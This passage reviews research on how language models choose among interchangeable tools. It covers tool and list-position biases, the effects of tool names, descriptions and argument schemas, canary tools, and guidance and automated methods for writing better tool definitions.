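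Since the tools in a group are interchangeable, a model with no preferences would give each one a fifth of the calls. The researchers measure how far a model departs from this with the total variation distance:

δ = ½ × Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is tool i's share of the calls. Suppose five weather tools receive shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first tool's share is 0.4 above an equal share of 0.2, and the other four are each 0.1 below it, so δ = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. To make the shares equal, 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool. With five tools, δ can't exceed 0.8, its value when one tool gets every call.

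The same formula works for places in the list. A model that always called one company's tool would have a tool bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0, because the rotation puts that tool in every place equally often. A model that always called the first tool on the list would have a tool bias of 0 and a position bias of 0.8. The seven models showed both kinds of bias:

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
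|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

A model that always called the first tool would average 0.4, and most of these models were not far from that. Within a group, a model usually either chose one tool much more often than the others or strongly favoured one position in the list, and only occasionally did both. Most of the models also tended to choose the same tools. In the group for finding coordinates, some tools received ten times as many calls as others that did the same job.

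To find out why the models favoured some tools, the researchers measured seven features of the 50 tools, including the number of arguments, the length and readability of the text, the number of promotional words, and how close the descriptions were in meaning to the requests. Closeness in meaning was the best predictor, but a weak one. Its correlation with a tool's selection rate was at most 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

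Together, the seven features explained from 14% of the variation in selection rates (GPT-4.1 mini, R² = 0.143) to 39% (ToolLLaMA, R² = 0.387). With only 50 tools, seven irrelevant features would explain about 14% on average by chance, so the GPT-4.1 mini result is little evidence that any of them mattered. The number of promotional words had no clear relation to the selection rate, although adding praise to one of two identical tools can bring it most of the calls. Real tools differ in so many ways that a correlation across 50 of them could easily miss such an effect.

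### Scrambling the fields

Editing the tools gives more direct evidence. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced tool names with random strings, scrambled the tool and field descriptions, and measured how much the shares changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-turbo.

Scrambling everything at once changed the tools' shares of calls the most. With Gemini, scrambling all the descriptions and field descriptions but leaving the names intact moved 45% of calls to a different tool. Scrambling only the description of each group's most popular tool moved 42%, and swapping that description with the least popular tool's moved 34%. Changing the names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the field descriptions had the least effect. GPT-3.5-turbo was less sensitive overall, but its choices also depended more on descriptions than on names or field descriptions.

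The results behind these averages varied widely between groups. In one group, swapping the two descriptions swapped the tools' popularity, as we would expect if the model chose by description alone. In another, the same swap changed almost nothing.

Gemini's choices became less even when the researchers scrambled the descriptions and field descriptions. Its tool bias rose to between 0.42 and 0.43, whether or not they also scrambled the tool names. Blankenstein and colleagues attribute the remaining preferences partly to priors, or tendencies the model already has from training. However, they left the argument names in place. Even with five meaningless descriptions, a model could still distinguish a tool that took a "city" argument from one that took a "q", so some of these preferences may have come from the argument schema.

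They also showed that training can create a preference. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service, in formats such as blog posts, release notes and how-to guides. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the tool definitions in the test stayed the same. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the training. The researchers compared the model only with the version from before this training, not with a copy trained on neutral text, so some of the change may have come from the extra training in general. The service's share also stayed below the 20% expected from an equal split. Still, a well-known provider could have an advantage that no one would find by reading its tool definition.

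### One field at a time

Li and colleagues, who tested fuller descriptions on five models from 2026, made similarly modest edits to the other fields. They had found that argument schemas vary a lot between tools that otherwise look alike. In records of 367,174 MCP tools, 169 email tools were named send_email, and they used 78 different sets of arguments. The most common set appeared in only 15% of the 169 tools.

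For each of five tasks, they compared a common version of a field with a rarer one, both taken from real tools:

| Task | Tool name: common / rarer | Arguments: common / rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `send_email` / `send_gmail` | `to`, `subject`, `body` / `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
| Get the weather | `get_weather` / `weather_current` | `location` / `input` |
| Create an issue in a code repository | `create_issue` / `create_github_issue` | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` / one open-ended object, `params_dict` |
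| Place an order | `place_order` / `create_order` | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` / the same three inside `create_order_requests` |
| Propose a change to code (a pull request) | `create_pull_request` / `create_pr` | separate `owner` and `repo` / one combined `repository` |

They also varied the name of the server, which an MCP host often puts in front of the tool's name. Each comparison changed one field and kept the other three the same, apart from a random two-letter suffix to distinguish the tools. The requests never mentioned a tool or server by name.

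The full version of their conditional logit model gives the probability that a model calls the tool in place i:

P(i) = exp(β × xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × xⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the common version of the field (or the fuller description) and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β measures how much that version attracts the model, and γᵢ measures how much place i attracts it compared with the last place. Suppose one of three tools has the favoured version and the places make no difference, so every γ is zero. The favoured tool's probability is then

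e^β / (e^β + 2)

For GPT-5.4 mini and the email task, β was 4.13 for the argument schema. Since e^4.13 is about 62, the tool with the common schema would get 62 / 64, or 97%, of the calls. For the fuller description β was 1.37, which gives 3.9 / 5.9, or 66%. Without any preference, the tool would get 33%.

Position can change this a lot. Suppose the favoured tool is listed last and the first position has a γ of 2, a number invented for this example. A tool favoured for its fuller description would then get only 32% of the calls, while one favoured for its common schema would still get 88%.

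Across all tasks and models, with three candidate tools, the results were:

| Field edited | Estimates clearly different from zero | Median size of those effects | Share of calls at that size, for one favoured tool among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

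The last column again assumes that position makes no difference. The medians leave out the unclear estimates, so they overstate how much the tool name in particular usually mattered. For the argument schema, they also leave out two cases that had no numerical estimate because the model chose the common version every time. All the clear effects of descriptions and tool names favoured the fuller or more common version. One schema effect and two server-name effects went the other way.

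Tool names probably mattered little because both versions were sensible. The name get_weather has no strong advantage over weather_current when the same description follows each. A meaningless or misleading name could still cause errors. Wu and colleagues tested three models with numbered labels instead of names, and one made more mistakes.

The benefit of a fuller description depended on how many other tools had one. When only one of three email tools had the fuller description, β was 2.17 for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.50 for Gemini and 3.86 for DeepSeek. When two of the three had it, the effect disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek, and Gemini preferred the tool with the brief description (β = −1.83). The models may therefore have chosen the fuller description partly because it stood out. The preference for the common schema was much steadier.

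Real tools usually differ in several fields at once. Another test compared two email tools that differed in all four fields, and assigned each field's versions independently. The argument schema had the largest effect for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.7-Plus the description had a larger effect (3.40) than the schema (2.79).

### What the arguments tell the model

Models may prefer some schemas for good reasons. The `params_dict` version of the issue tool accepts an object but doesn't say what should go in it, so a model that chooses it has to guess the labels. All five models chose the version with separate arguments in at least 93% of trials. In the order task, both versions list the same three values and differ only in whether those values are inside an object. The preference was weaker and less consistent in that task, with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini showing a clear preference and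 DeepSeek showing none.

The email task was the most revealing. Li and colleagues took two email tools with the arguments `to`, `subject` and `body`, and renamed one argument in one of them. A model with no preference would call each tool half the time.

| Renamed argument | Selection rate of the renamed tool, across five models |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1% to 10% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35% to 51% |
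| `body` becomes `text` | 46% to 55% |

The name "recipient_id" suggests an internal number or code, but the user had given an email address, so a model that avoids the tool may be making a reasonable guess that it can't supply the argument. This explanation is more likely than simple word matching, because the word "receiver" never appeared in the requests.

Field descriptions could correct that guess. When the researchers gave the recipient argument the same field description in both tools, the share of calls going to the tool with `to` fell from between 90% and 99% to between 50% and 60%, even though the misleading name was still there. In the order task, by contrast, adding field descriptions to the grouped arguments helped some models and hurt others.

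The form of the request mattered too. A user can name a code repository by giving its owner and title separately or by writing a single path such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard". All five models preferred the tool with separate arguments when the request gave the parts separately. When the request gave a single path, this preference weakened for every model, and Qwen's reversed, from 6.05 to −1.01. The effect of a tool's schema can therefore depend on how users word the same request.

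Li and colleagues then added an optional `cc` argument, for sending copies of an email, to one of two otherwise identical tools. When no copy was requested, the models mostly called whichever tool came first, and the tool with `cc` got between 45% and 63% of the calls. When a copy was requested, all five models chose the tool with `cc` in every valid trial, even when it came second. Neither description mentioned copies, so the models must have relied on the argument schema.

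A bad argument name could still lead models to the wrong tool. When the tool with `cc` used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of the trials that asked for a copy. In the rest, they called the other tool, which could not send a copy. Names can matter for smaller models too. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools (2025)* reports gains from renaming tools and arguments to suit the model.

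### Why the two studies rank the fields differently

Blankenstein and colleagues found that tool descriptions mattered most and parameters least, while Li and colleagues found the largest effects in the parameter schema. But the two studies changed different parts of the parameters. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the field descriptions and left the arguments' names and structure alone. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure, and in their main comparisons the arguments had no field descriptions. A model could understand an argument named `location` without a description, but it would learn much less from one named `input`.

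The edits to the descriptions were just as different. A scrambled description no longer states what the tool does, but in Li and colleagues' comparisons even the weaker description stated it, for example "Get current weather for a location." The fuller version only added details about the argument and the result. Removing a tool's purpose could easily have a larger effect than adding such details.

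The size of each effect therefore applies only to the particular edit tested, and neither study ranks the fields in general. A general ranking would need edits of equal strength, and it isn't clear how to judge whether a new argument name is as strong an edit as a new sentence. The two studies also used different tools and models. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled real tools that already differed in every field and tested two older models, while Li and colleagues used near copies and newer models.

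These results still fit together fairly well. To choose a tool, a model needs information about what the tool does and whether the model can supply its arguments. The schema can determine the choice when the description states the purpose clearly or when several tools share the same purpose. If the description is unreadable, the model must infer the purpose from whatever else is available.

### Arguments the model cannot supply

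Every tool in Li and colleagues' study could do the job, except when a request asked for a copy of an email. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, added tools that the model should avoid. These "canary tools" are copies of real ones, each with a particular flaw. One kind renames the arguments and adds a required `api_key` (a password-like code for a web service) that the model doesn't have.

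They gave eight models 120 tasks, with the original tools available alongside the canaries. This table shows how often a model called a canary of each kind at least once, among the tasks that included one:

| Flaw in the canary tool | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims more power than the task needs | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs a login but doesn't mention it | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
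| Covers one fixed case and takes no arguments | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Returns stored, possibly stale data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Has an old date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Requires an argument the model lacks | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The hosted models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, almost never called the tool that required an unavailable key. Llama called it in just under a quarter of the tasks, and Qwen in 29%. For example, Llama called get_weather_v2 to get the weather in Delhi, although it had no key and the ordinary weather tool was on the list. The larger models may have avoided the canary tools because of the impossible requirement, but those tools also had renamed arguments, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that an unfamiliar name alone could make a model less likely to call a tool.

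The hosted models were much more likely to choose a tool with an exaggerated description. When a user asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called advanced_convert_units, which was described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of convert_units. It called canaries of this kind in 58% of the tasks that included them. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a more powerful converter could still give the right answer.

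Anand and Chattaraj repeated the tasks with a more modest description, such as "optimized variant with extended precision", and GPT-4.1's rate fell only to 49%. But they kept the names, which still described the tool as "advanced", so this test can't separate the remaining effect of the description from that of the name.

### Where a tool comes in the list

List order matters most when little else distinguishes the tools. In Li and colleagues' order task, all five models called the first of two tools in at least 92% of trials when only the names differed. Claude called the first tool every time when only the descriptions differed, and Qwen did so whichever field the researchers changed.

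Strong differences between the tools could outweigh the effect of list position. GPT-5.4 mini chose the order tool with separate arguments 97% of the time, wherever it appeared in the list, and Claude did so 76% of the time. When the two email tools differed in all four fields, the schema affected the choice more than list position did for all four models with precise estimates.

Wang found the same pattern with GPT-5.4-nano. When the tools were identical, a tool's share of the calls was 72 percentage points higher if it was listed first rather than second. The gap was 47 points when the tools were equivalent but worded differently, and it disappeared when only one tool covered the region or language the user needed. Praise could outweigh position. A tool described with all four kinds of praise got 98% of the model's calls when listed second, more than the 76% that a plainly described tool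 got when listed first.

Models don't always prefer the first tool in the list. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time, but it always chose the first in several of Li and colleagues' comparisons. Nano switched to favouring the second place when one tool combined praise with a numerical limit too small for the task. A developer can't assume that the top of the list is the best place, even for a model that someone has already tested.

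Order matters much less when the tools do different things. With 15 distinct tools, Wu and colleagues found that post-trained models of at least 4 billion parameters stayed near 100% accuracy wherever the right tool appeared in the list, except for occasional drops when it came last.

Moving the right tool to the top of the list is also a poor way to fix a model's wrong choices. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tried this on 900 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, pooled over three models. The models had named the wrong tool in 198 of these cases. The move corrected 36 of those errors (18%) but turned about as many correct choices into errors, so accuracy stayed at 78%.

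In 80% of the failures Chen examined, the model had given more attention to the correct tool's definition than to any other. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Artificially increasing the attention to that definition corrected 91% of the errors, although this requires knowing the right tool in advance. Chen concludes that the models had found the right definition but failed to turn it into the right call, which would explain why placing it more prominently helped so little.

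*LongFuncEval (2025)* filled the context with up to 120,000 tokens of tool definitions and found that the correct tool's position affected accuracy more as the list grew. The direction of the effect again varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the correct tool came late in the list, while Granite 3.1 8B did worst when it was in the middle.

### Fixed order and random choice

The Model Context Protocol specification advises returning tools in the same order each time, which helps caching. But if a model favours the first of two similar tools, a fixed order gives the same tool that advantage in every conversation.

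Within one server this may not matter much, because a single developer wrote the tools and probably designed them for different tasks. Tools that overlap come mainly from different servers, and the host decides which server's tools come first. A host that always lists servers in the order the user connected them would follow the advice, but could still send nearly every weather request to the server that was connected first.

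Wang recommends randomising the order of tools. If a host shuffled the list before every request, it would lose most of the savings from caching. Shuffling once at the start of each conversation would avoid most of this loss, because the order would stay fixed after that. A host could also put the interchangeable tools at the end of the list and shuffle only those, so that the definitions before them stay in the cache.

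Shuffling the list spreads the benefit of a good position between tools, but a model that favours one tool will still choose it wherever it appears. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore use a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list every candidate tool that could handle the request. The program picks one of these at random and gives only that tool to the main model, which writes the call.

The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of which were suitable. Of the tools it selected, 99.6% were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. With this arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini's tool bias fell from 0.34 to 0.11 and its position bias from 0.42 to 0.08. One weather tool still received few calls, perhaps because the main model had trouble using it even when it was the only tool available.

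The method adds another model call to each request, and its filter still relies on the tool definitions being accurate. It also chooses at random among the suitable tools. This is fair to the companies that offer them, but a weather service that is slow or often wrong, for example, will get as many requests as a better one.

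## How to write descriptions and what better ones achieve

The developer of a tool controls its name, description and argument schema, but often not the other tools on the list or their order. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish advice on writing definitions, and they agree on most of it:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State it explicitly | Explain in detail what the tool does |
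| When to use the tool, and when not to | Put this in the system prompt | Put this in the description |
| Arguments | Give the purpose and format of each | Explain what each one means and how it changes the tool's behaviour |
| Limits | Include edge cases | Include caveats, such as information the tool does not return |
| Results | Explain what the output represents | Shown in the example of a good description |
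| Examples | Add them, especially to correct repeated errors, but they may hurt reasoning models | Consider them for complex tools, in a separate field |
| Length | No figure | At least three or four sentences |

The guides differ most clearly on where to explain when the model should use a tool, though even OpenAI's guide defines the description field as "details on when and how to use the function". The description is the safer place for developers of MCP servers, because they don't write the host's system prompt.

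OpenAI also suggests an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets. If not, the developer should add answers to the questions that person would ask. The test is quick and catches most missing facts, but a person can misread a description in the same way as a model. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up a scientific work's year of publication. For a question about Newton's law of universal gravitation, a model passed the name of the law as the title. It needed to know that the tool expects the full title of the work, *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and many interns would have made the same mistake.

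Some problems are better solved in the schema than in the description. OpenAI's example is a light-switch function with two true-or-false arguments, "on" and "off", which lets the model set both to true. A single argument with two permitted values makes that impossible, so the developer doesn't have to explain the rule.

### Rewriting get_weather

Neither company follows its own advice in its get_weather example. OpenAI's description has seven words and Anthropic's has eight. Suppose a developer starts with something worse:

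```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Gets weather data.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "units": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

The service behind this tool reports conditions at the weather station nearest to a city, once an hour. The developer can improve the definition one sentence at a time, and each addition should settle something the model would otherwise have to guess:

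| Added text | What it decides |
|---|---|
| "Returns the current temperature, wind speed and rainfall for one city." | Whether the tool can answer the question, and that a comparison of two cities takes two calls |
| "Use it when the answer depends on the weather now, even if the user does not mention weather." | Whether to call the tool for "Do I need a coat?" |
| "Do not use it for forecasts or past weather." | Whether to look for another tool when the user asks about tomorrow |
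| "Readings can be up to an hour old." | Whether to call again after ten minutes, and how to report a fast-moving storm |
| "If the tool cannot find the city, ask the user for a larger one nearby." | What to do after an error |
| For location: "City and country in English, e.g. Paris, France. For US cities, add the state." | How to write the argument, and how to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas |
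| For units: "Use the user's preferred scale if known, otherwise the one used in the city's country." | Which value to choose when the user doesn't give one |

The finished definition also limits the units to two values:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the current temperature, wind speed and rainfall for one city. Use it when the answer depends on the weather now, even if the user does not mention weather. Do not use it for forecasts or past weather. Readings can be up to an hour old. If the tool cannot find the city, ask the user for a larger one nearby.",
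  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country in English, e.g. Paris, France. For US cities, add the state."
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Use the user's preferred scale if known, otherwise the one used in the city's country."
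      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

The description is now 61 words long, and those words add to the length of every request. It doesn't mention get_forecast by name, because the developer can't be sure every host will offer that tool. The developer also has to keep the description accurate. If the service starts updating every ten minutes, the sentence about hourly readings will be wrong, and no schema check will catch it.

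### Defects in 856 tools

Few public tools have descriptions like this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three inexpensive models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components, based on Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, including tutorials, research papers and forum discussions. An average score below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell".

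| Component | What it should contain | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Known limits and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameter explanation | What each argument means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences | 79.1% |
| Examples | Illustrations of correct use | 77.9% |
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |

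Nearly all the tools (97.1%) had at least one defect. That standard is demanding, since a very simple tool could fail just for having a one-sentence description, so the 56% with an unclear purpose are more worrying, though they include borderline cases such as airbnb_search, whose purpose scored 3, 2 and 3. Official servers did not score significantly better than community ones. PayPal's create_invoice tool has the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link.", which leaves open whether the customer receives the invoice or the model still has to send the link.

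A poor description can lead the model to request far more data than it needs, even when it chooses the right tool. Hasan and colleagues give the example of get_historical_stock_prices, a tool on a Yahoo Finance server. Its description called for either a period or "start and end", but did not give the exact names or format of the date arguments. In their scenario, a user asks what happened to a share around last March. Because the description doesn't explain how to enter dates, the model requests a period long enough to include March. If that period is two years, the tool returns prices for about 500 trading days, more than twenty times the roughly 21 in March, and all of them go into the model's context.

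In another version of the server, the description names the arguments start_date and end_date and gives the format yyyy-mm-dd. The model can then request only the days around March. This fix works only if the tool's schema also accepts those arguments.

The researchers learned some facts about the tool only by running it. A request for Salesforce's share price on 2 December 2020 alone returned nothing, because the tool needs a range of dates. The rewritten description includes advice, missing from the old one, to set the end date one day later than expected.

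### What full rewriting changed

Hasan and colleagues tested better descriptions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web search and 3D design. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions to cover all the components. They also tried each tool on at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail, so that the examples and limits in the descriptions came from real results.

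| Model | Tasks completed, original descriptions | Rewritten | Average steps, original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

Across only four models, the median gain in task success was 5.85 percentage points and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Across the 23 combinations of model and area that ran, the median gain in task success was only 2.57 points. Much of the improvement came from finance, where every model gained between 15 and 32.5 points.

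Results got worse in four of the 24 planned combinations, which is weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm. In three of them, the difference was a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed 10 of 55 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had used a different search server from the original benchmark's.

The comparison is also weaker for three of the models because their results with the original descriptions came from the benchmark's own paper, as running everything again would have cost too much. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both the original and rewritten descriptions in the same set-up. With the rewritten ones, it completed 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant improvement, and needed 26% fewer steps on average. Its rewrites were shorter, covering only purpose, guidelines and limitations, because its context was too small for the rest. The study's most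 reliable comparison therefore shows a gain in success without the extra steps, though the shorter text may be part of the reason.

### Shorter versions

Hasan and colleagues then removed components from the rewritten descriptions in five combinations of model and area. These are the shares of tasks completed, with the original descriptions for comparison:

| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
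|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Full rewrite | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Without examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameter explanation | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

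No version was best for every kind of task. In finance, descriptions with only the purpose and guidelines did better than the full rewrite, possibly because the limitations listed for the share-price tool included a confusing remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation". The full rewrite was clearly ahead in location tasks. In web search, every version did worse than the original, which also suggests that the new search server caused the drop.

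Removing the examples caused no statistically significant loss, but with only 19 to 55 tasks in each area, the test could easily have missed a small loss. In web search, the success rate fell from 18.2% to 12.7%. The result fits Anthropic's advice to prioritize descriptions over examples. It barely tests OpenAI's warning about reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder do not reason at length before they answer. OpenAI gives no figures to support that warning.

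The results slightly overstate how well the short versions work, because the researchers picked the best of several for each area after seeing how they performed. Still, a developer can reasonably start with the purpose and guidelines and add the rest where tests show a benefit. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports this approach, since a clear description of what a tool does and when to use it attracted the most calls.

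### Automatic rewriting

A developer can automate this process of testing and editing. The basic algorithm is:

```text
current = original definitions
repeat a few times:
    run the model on practice tasks with the current definitions
    collect the wrong tools and wrong arguments
    give these errors to an editor model, which writes new definitions
    run the practice tasks again with the new definitions
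    if the score is higher: current = new definitions
test the final definitions on tasks the editor has not seen
```

The check before accepting an edit matters because a new sentence that recovers calls to one tool can also lose correct calls to another. The last step guards against definitions that fit only the practice tasks.

*Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) divides the editing among three editors, one for the summaries used to search for tools, one for the descriptions and one for the argument schemas. If the model finds both a hotel tool and a flight tool but chooses the wrong one, only the description editor gets the error. If it chooses the flight tool but writes the date in words, the error goes to the schema editor, which can add the format YYYY-MM-DD.

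The VGCO method was tested on the 100 most common tools in a public dataset. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the definitions. DRAFT is an earlier method in which a model tries out each tool and revises its documentation.

| Definitions | Right tools found by search | Right tool chosen | Right arguments | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 71.5% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
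| DRAFT | 96.6% | 82.0% | 71.0% | 56.3% |
| VGCO | 98.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 61.0% |

The last column is a calculation, so the true rate for complete calls could differ if the errors tend to fall on the same requests. Most of the improvement over the original definitions came with DRAFT, and VGCO added two or three points at each stage. The quality of the editor mattered more, and VGCO reached only 48.7% with Llama 3.3 as the editor. The test used new requests but the same tools the editor had worked on.

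The loop may not need many rounds. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft assistant that passes requests to nine skills, such as email and calendar scheduling. They replaced one skill's description at a time. A single rewrite based on past errors gave an average F1 score of 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for hand-tuned descriptions. (F1 combines the share of selected skills that were right with the share of right skills that the system selected.) Tuning one skill took 120 minutes by hand and 3.8 minutes automatically.

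However, descriptions that a model wrote from each skill's name alone, without seeing any errors, already scored 78.4%. With so few skills, there was little left to gain. On a public benchmark with about 16,000 tools, where the system first had to search for candidates, one rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points, and up to ten rounds of rewriting raised it by 4.65.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that no wording can separate two skills whose jobs really overlap. In their assistant, one skill searched for people and another retrieved internal knowledge, including information about people. Rewriting the second skill's description raised its practice score from 58.1% to 88.9%, but the assistant's test score was only 1.6 points higher than the hand-tuned version's. The gap is less striking than it looks, because the practice score covers one skill and the test score covers all nine. Still, they sensibly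 suggest that developers redraw the boundary between skills that share a job.

Later methods let the editor make more kinds of changes. *JTPRO* (2026) revises the host's general instructions together with the tool and field descriptions. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) lets the editor add text and remove distracting text, then keeps the version that does best on separate validation tasks.

All these methods need tasks with known answers. Guo and colleagues instead trained a small model to improve descriptions without running the new tool. It learned from descriptions that another process had refined through trial and error. One new tool scored how walkable a place is, but its developer had copied a field description from a film database, with the permitted values "movie, series, episode". The model inferred from the definition alone that the format should be JSON and that latitude must lie between −90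 and 90. The new descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. The researchers warn that the model may sometimes add limits that a tool does not have, an error that running the tool could reveal.

### Renaming and shortening

Small models often call a tool by a name that sounds right but isn't on the list. PA-Tool, the renaming method in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, gives the tool a name the model would have chosen itself. It shows the model a description of the tool or argument and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. It then scores each suggestion sᵢ by counting the others that are spelled similarly:

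φ(sᵢ) = number of other suggestions sⱼ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × L

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and L is the length of the longest suggestion. Suppose the model proposes only get_weather, fetch_weather, get_weather_now and get_current_conditions. The longest has 22 characters, so two names count as similar if they are at most 4.4 changes apart. The name get_weather is three changes from fetch_weather and four from get_weather_now, so it scores 2. Those two names score 1 each and get_current_conditions scores 0, so PA-Tool chooses get_weather. The host keeps a list that maps the new names back to the old ones.

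With these names, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of cases on one benchmark, up from 58.1%, and calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80% overall. Arguments improved much less, from 17.1% to 18.1% for the same model. Names chosen by two software engineers often worked about as well. On a test with similar tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.3% with the engineers' names, 70.4% with PA-Tool's and 61.5% with the original names.

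EasyTool keeps the names and turns long documentation into short instructions. Guo and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1. The success rate rose from 49.5% to 52.5% on the film database TMDB and from 34.9% to 43.2% on the music service Spotify. But on one group of single-step requests from another benchmark, the share of correct subtasks fell from 73.0% to 67.4%. They attribute the fall to EasyTool's prompts being designed for older models, but the same prompts helped GPT-4.1 on TMDB and Spotify. Shortening may help when the documentation contains a lot of irrelevant text and hurt when it removes a fact the model needs.

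PA-Tool is therefore mainly a remedy for small models that write the wrong names. EasyTool deals with excess text, which can affect any model.

### Stronger models

Careful wording may become less important as models improve. A strong model is more likely to guess that a location should include the country, or to recover when a call fails. Guo and colleagues' descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on a function-calling benchmark by at most 1.43 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by at most 2.39. In *ToolSmith* (2026), tools made by a better model raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by six or seven points, but GPT-5's by only about two. That comparison changed the tools themselves as well as their descriptions.

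Fuller descriptions can still help, though. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) compared full descriptions with minimal ones on seven open models. A measure labelled TFR, apparently the rate of failed tool calls, was higher with minimal descriptions for every model. It rose from 0.031 to 0.081 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.046 to 0.097 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The much older Llama 3.1 8B failed more often with both kinds of description, but its rate rose by a smaller proportion, from 0.225 to 0.273. Another measure showed no consistent benefit from full descriptions, and Gemma 4 31B did better on it with minimal ones.

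Strong models also still respond to how a tool's abilities are described. In *ATP-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shifted between searching for images and generating them when the researchers changed how the prompt described those abilities. GPT-5 changed much less. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which could benefit even less from extra detail.

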